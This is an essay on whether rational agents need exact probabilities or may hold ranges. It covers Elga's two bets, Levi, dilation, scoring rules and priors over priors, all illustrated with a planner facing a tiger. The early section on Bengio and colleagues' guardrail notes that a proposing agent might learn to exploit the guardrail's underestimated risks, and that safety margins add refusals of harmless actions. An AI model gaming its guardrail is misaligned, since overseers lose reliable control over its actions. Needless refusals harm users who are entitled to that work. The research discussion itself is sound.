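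The planner can avoid w by keeping each hypothesis whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior. By the posterior floor, the true hypothesis stays on this list with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever its prior. But a broad prior always includes hypotheses that fit everything so far and predict disaster at the next step. The evidence has only raised their probability, so the list always contains some of them, and the bound on harm is always close to 1. Choosing a w removes them, and amounts to judging how contrived the truth can be.

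### Posteriors that nobody can compute

Exact Bayesian updating with a broad prior is far beyond any computer. The bound on harm is particularly sensitive to approximation errors because it depends on hypotheses with small posteriors. If the planner estimates its posterior from 100 hypotheses drawn at random from it, a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.005 is missing from the sample 61 percent of the time. The planner needs 919 draws to reduce that to 1 percent.

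Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose training neural networks to estimate posteriors and to search directly for cautious hypotheses. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, especially since an agent that proposes actions might learn to find ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The 2026 paper on the trained predictor recommends wider safety margins and withholding answers when the error may be large. Both measures add to the refusals of harmless actions that a small w already causes.

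## Is it rational to hold bounds instead of one number?

A planner with bounds needs a special choice rule, may want to reverse its plans halfway, and can face dilation, where every possible observation widens a range of probabilities. A planner with one exact prior has none of these problems. Some philosophers conclude that a perfectly rational agent would always have exact probabilities, even if people and programs fall short of that. Others think it is a mistake to hold an exact probability when the evidence is too thin to support it.

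### The case for bounds

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) begins with an example that favours the view it opposes. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. The evidence gives no reason to choose 54 percent over 18 or 91 as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. James Joyce argues that a belief should be no more precise than the evidence, so a person should keep every probability that the evidence does not exclude. He thinks it is wrong to say one half merely because the evidence favours neither side.

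Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls a probability *imprecise* if the person has, or ought to have, one exact number but can't say what it is. He calls it *indeterminate* if the person has judged several numbers permissible. More computing power or self-knowledge would remove imprecision but not indeterminacy. Elga accepts that the dispute is about indeterminacy, and asks what an agent with unlimited computing power and the same evidence should believe.

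Levi's other argument, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002), is that nobody can defend a change of prior without begging the question unless indeterminate probabilities are allowed. Suppose one adviser gives "left" a probability of 0.3, another gives it 0.7, and they want to settle the matter by argument. If they reason from either number, they have already assumed the adviser with the other number is wrong. They have to retreat to a position that permits both numbers, and then look for reasons to narrow it.

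Elga's conclusion requires everyone to have an exact number, but it allows two people with the same evidence to rationally have different ones, such as 0.3 and 0.7. So it isn't enough to object that the evidence fails to single out one number. Joyce and Levi need the stronger claim that the evidence makes every exact number unwarranted.

### Two bets

Elga's argument uses two bets on some claim H. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. You care only about money, you know in advance that you will be offered Bet A and then Bet B, and you will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both bets gains you 5 for certain, while refusing both gains you nothing.

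Anyone who maximises expected value with an exact probability accepts at least one of the two bets. If H has probability p, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. These values add up to 5, so at least one bet is worth 2.5 or more.

Now let H be "the tiger is on the left", with the usual probability range of 0.3 to 0.7. Each bet by itself is worth between −2.5 and 7.5. The planner's response depends on its choice rule.

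| Planner's rule | If it judges each bet by itself | If it judges the pair as one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Refuses both | Takes both |
| Best-case | Takes both | Takes one |
| Hurwicz's mix | Refuses both if η is above 0.75, otherwise takes both | Takes both if η is above 0.25, otherwise takes one |
| Minimax regret | Takes both | Takes both |
| Interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility | May refuse both | Takes one or both |

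A planner that judges the two bets as one decision never refuses both, because taking both is better than refusing both wherever the tiger is.

Elga thinks that an agent who knows what is coming and still ends up with nothing is not perfectly rational. He offers no further argument for this premise and asks the reader to imagine the case vividly. Levi denies the premise. In his view, someone with several permissible probabilities need not use the same one in two separate decisions.

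### What foresight repairs

Elga's paper listed the worst-case rule among those that permit refusing both bets. Elga (2012) withdraws this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. A planner that looks ahead can work backwards from Bet B. If it has taken Bet A, it would also take B, because taking B guarantees a gain of 5, while refusing B leaves it with a bet that may be worth −2.5. If it has refused A, it would also refuse B. Its first choice is therefore between a sure 5 and nothing, so it takes A.

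The planner doesn't have to commit to anything in advance here, because its rule still has it take Bet B when the time comes, as long as it counts the unsettled Bet A in that decision. If it considered only what B adds, it would refuse B and hold only A.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, discusses a very similar pair of bets, each of which wins 55 or loses 45. Peter Walley had worried that a cautious person might refuse both. Levi replies that someone who foresees both choices should consider them together, someone who doesn't foresee the second has nothing to worry about, and someone who is unsure whether it will come should allow for that uncertainty. Suppose that in Elga's case, with the range of 0.3 to 0.7, Bet B will follow with probability q. The lowest expected value of taking Bet A is then 5q − 2.5(1 − q), so a worst-case planner should take it if q is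 above one third.

Foresight helps less with the permissive rules. Under E-admissibility, a planner may refuse Bet A because A is worth −2.5 at a prior of 0.7, then refuse Bet B because B is worth −2.5 at a prior of 0.3. The planner can't work backwards, because the rule doesn't determine which permitted option it will choose later. It needs a second rule for choosing among them. If it uses the worst-case rule, it takes both bets, by the same backward reasoning as before. Levi allows such a second rule but does not require one.

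### Letting the earlier choice count

Elga also considers defending unsharp probabilities with the *midpoint rule*, under which a person bets as if the probability were in the middle of the range. This rules out refusing both bets. But if the probability of toothpaste is anywhere between 10 and 80 percent, the rule makes a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it can hardly support an exact price.

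The philosopher Sarah Moss found that a person who follows the midpoint rule may not even bet like someone with exact probabilities. In the three-door example, lower bounds of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16 with a slack of 0.2 give midpoints of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26, which sum to 1.10. Someone who paid those prices for a ticket on each door would spend 1.10 to win exactly 1.

Another proposal is that acting narrows the range. Someone who refuses Bet A would drop every prior under which refusing was a mistake, leaving "left" with a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, and would then take Bet B. Elga objects that, by this reasoning, a person would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho. The planner in the two-door problem would likewise stop considering plan 3/2, which is best only if the tiger is probably on the right, although it had learned nothing about the tiger.

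The planner could instead keep its beliefs unchanged and follow a plan such as "if I refuse A, I take B". Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she is offered Bet B after refusing Bet A, and in another she is offered only Bet B. Her beliefs about H and the results of each choice are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one and allow her to refuse it in the other. He gives the same reply to the proposal that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not.

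This argument assumes that only Sally's present beliefs and the future consequences matter. Defenders of *resolute choice*, such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, reject that assumption because people who keep their plans often do better by their own standards. Elga thinks that for someone who doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors. This dispute leaves the question about ideal agents open, but the designer of a planning program can avoid the loss by having the program store the fact that it refused Bet A.

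In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler attacks the principle itself, arguing that Elga has not shown that only exact probabilities satisfy it. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) argues that a person can evade Elga's argument if an unsharp probability is a case of vagueness, like a borderline case of "tall". If so, refusing both bets is definitely a mistake because it is a mistake under every exact probability in the range, although it may be indefinite which refusal was wrong. This answer doesn't suit Levi, whose agent isn't vague about anything and has clearly judged several numbers permissible.

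Moss argues the opposite in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), treating choices spread over time as evidence for unsharp beliefs. On her account, someone who is torn acts by identifying with one of the exact probabilities in the range, and may later identify with another. People in hard moral dilemmas also change sides without learning anything new, and they aren't obviously irrational. If Moss is right, Elga's premise is too strong, because a person could refuse Bet A, sincerely change sides, and refuse Bet B.

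### White's coin

In 2009 the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue against unsharp beliefs. In a version with the tiger, a keeper who knows where the tiger is writes its true side on the heads face of a fair coin and the other side on the tails face. The keeper tosses the coin, and you see the word "left" but can't tell which face it is on. You now know that the coin landed heads exactly if the tiger is on the left, so those two events must have the same probability.

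White argues that seeing the word gives you no evidence about where the tiger is, since "left" was as likely to come up as "right" wherever the tiger was. He also argues that it gives you no evidence about how a fair coin landed. If neither probability changes, the probability that the tiger is on the left must have been exactly one half from the start, and the range of 0.3 to 0.7 was a mistake.

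But the same reasoning would refute an exact prior of 0.3. By Bayes' rule, someone with that prior lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.3 on seeing "left", and raises it to 0.7 on seeing "right". So the word is evidence about the coin for anyone whose probability for the tiger isn't exactly one half. Joyce accepts this, and therefore accepts that the probability of heads dilates from one half to the whole range.

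It is still strange to know in advance that, whichever word you see, your probability of heads will change from exactly one half to a range. This seems to violate Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, that people who foresee their future opinion should already hold it. But every prior in the set obeys the principle. Under the prior of 0.3, for example, the two words are equally likely, and the probabilities of heads after seeing them, 0.3 and 0.7, average to 0.5. The range for heads only summarizes the set, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such summaries leave out information. Here, the range leaves out that the probability of heads given each word was already unsettled in the set.

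The dilation can still be expensive. After seeing either word, a worst-case planner refuses to pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, although it would have bought the ticket beforehand. Over 1,000 tigers, each with its own coin, it forgoes a gain of about 50. But it does so because it reapplies the worst-case rule after each word, so the example counts against that way of choosing more than against having bounds.

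### Can anyone score a range for accuracy?

An employer can reward a forecaster for honestly reporting an exact probability by using a *proper scoring rule*. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who announces a probability of r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. A forecaster whose probability is p expects the lowest penalty from announcing p. Philosophers also use such scores to measure how close a belief is to the truth, and Joyce has argued that this closeness makes beliefs rational.

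These scores are hard to extend to ranges. Suppose a forecaster announces a range and receives the average of the Brier penalties for its two ends. Someone whose honest range is 0.3 to 0.7 would do better to announce exactly 0.5, since this lowers the expected penalty by 0.04 under every prior in the range. If the forecaster instead receives only the penalty for the better end, everyone should announce 0 to 1, because the penalty is then always zero.

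In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule makes honesty the only best policy for everyone who reports a range, the way the Brier score does for exact forecasts. A scoring rule assigns each range a pair of penalties, one for each outcome. For honesty to be the only best policy, no range's pair can be at least as good as another's for both outcomes, so the pairs must lie along a single falling curve. But the two ends of a range can vary separately, so ranges form a two-dimensional family, which can't fit onto a curve unless the rule jumps or gives two ranges the same penalties.

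In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that Joyce must give up either his view that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational or his view that beliefs needn't be exact. Their argument doesn't affect Levi's defence of suspended judgement, because that defence doesn't rest on accuracy.

In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues get around the theorem by scoring only exact forecasts, with an ordinary proper rule, and asking which forecasts a person's choice rule permits. E-admissibility permits exactly the probabilities in the person's set. If the set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, E-admissibility permits only those two forecasts, while maximality also permits every forecast between them.

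The worst-case rule permits only one forecast, which depends on the scoring rule. For a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the forecast is 0.5 with the Brier score but 0.577 with another proper score that the paper constructs. A worst-case planner's forecast therefore reveals little about its beliefs.

They also give a reason to care about sets with gaps. Suppose two experts agree that events E and F are independent. One gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the other 0.6 and 0.8. An equal mixture of the two opinions gives E a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.56 if F happens, so the events aren't independent in the mixture. Any lower bounds that allow both experts' opinions also allow this mixture, so they can't express the experts' agreement that the events are independent.

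Betting prices can also be used to elicit a range, but the answers depend on who is on the other side of the bet. An adviser who suspects that the other party knows where the tiger is should offer to buy a ticket on "left" only at 0 and to sell one only at 1. The adviser then cannot lose money, but the planner learns nothing from a range of 0 to 1.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) adds a decision-maker who will use the forecast. The decision-maker tells the forecaster how a set of probabilities might be reduced to a single probability, for instance by averaging or by taking the worst case. If the decision-maker announced only one method, the forecaster could tailor the report to it. The decision-maker therefore announces only the probabilities of choosing each of several methods.

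In a simplified version for the two doors, a fair coin decides whether the decision-maker will act on the low or the high end of the announced range, and the forecaster receives the Brier penalty for that end. A forecaster who adopts the same method judges the low end at a prior of 0.3 and the high end at 0.7, so they announce 0.3 to 0.7. But a forecaster who judges both cases at the same prior, whichever it is, still does better by announcing 0.5. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy only for forecasters who let the decision-maker's method settle their own indecision.

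### Would a prior over priors do the same job?

Someone who wants exact probabilities can still distinguish good evidence from poor evidence, because beliefs based on poor evidence change more readily. Suppose one planner knows that a fair coin chose the tiger's door, and another treats every chance of "left" between 0.3 and 0.7 as equally probable. Both give the next tiger a 0.5 probability of being on the left. If they then see ten tigers in a row on the left, each placed in the same way, the first planner stays at 0.5 and the second rises to 0.64.

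The second planner acts on the average prior when there is only one tiger, so it takes both of Elga's bets, keeps to its plans and never dilates. But it has no guarantee that holds across the range, and it will buy tickets at prices a worst-case planner would refuse. Levi would object that it has made a definite judgement without enough evidence.

A less demanding alternative is a *sensitivity check*, which means finding the best plan for several priors in the range and checking whether it changes. For the two doors, this takes the same calculations as E-admissibility and minimax regret, but people interpret the result differently. An analyst who thinks there is one right prior can conclude that refusing both of Elga's bets must be wrong, and can put more effort into finding that prior. Levi accepts that the range may be the final answer.

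When the range is narrow, this disagreement has little practical effect. It matters more for questions such as which charity will do the most good in the long run, where the range may be so wide that every option could be better or worse than every other. Some people conclude that an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer any option. Vasco Grilo's forum post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), which recommends Elga's paper, rejects that conclusion because it relies on unsharp probabilities. Exact numbers do produce a ranking, but Elga allows people with the same evidence to have different exact numbers, so two of them could rationally rank the charities in opposite orders.
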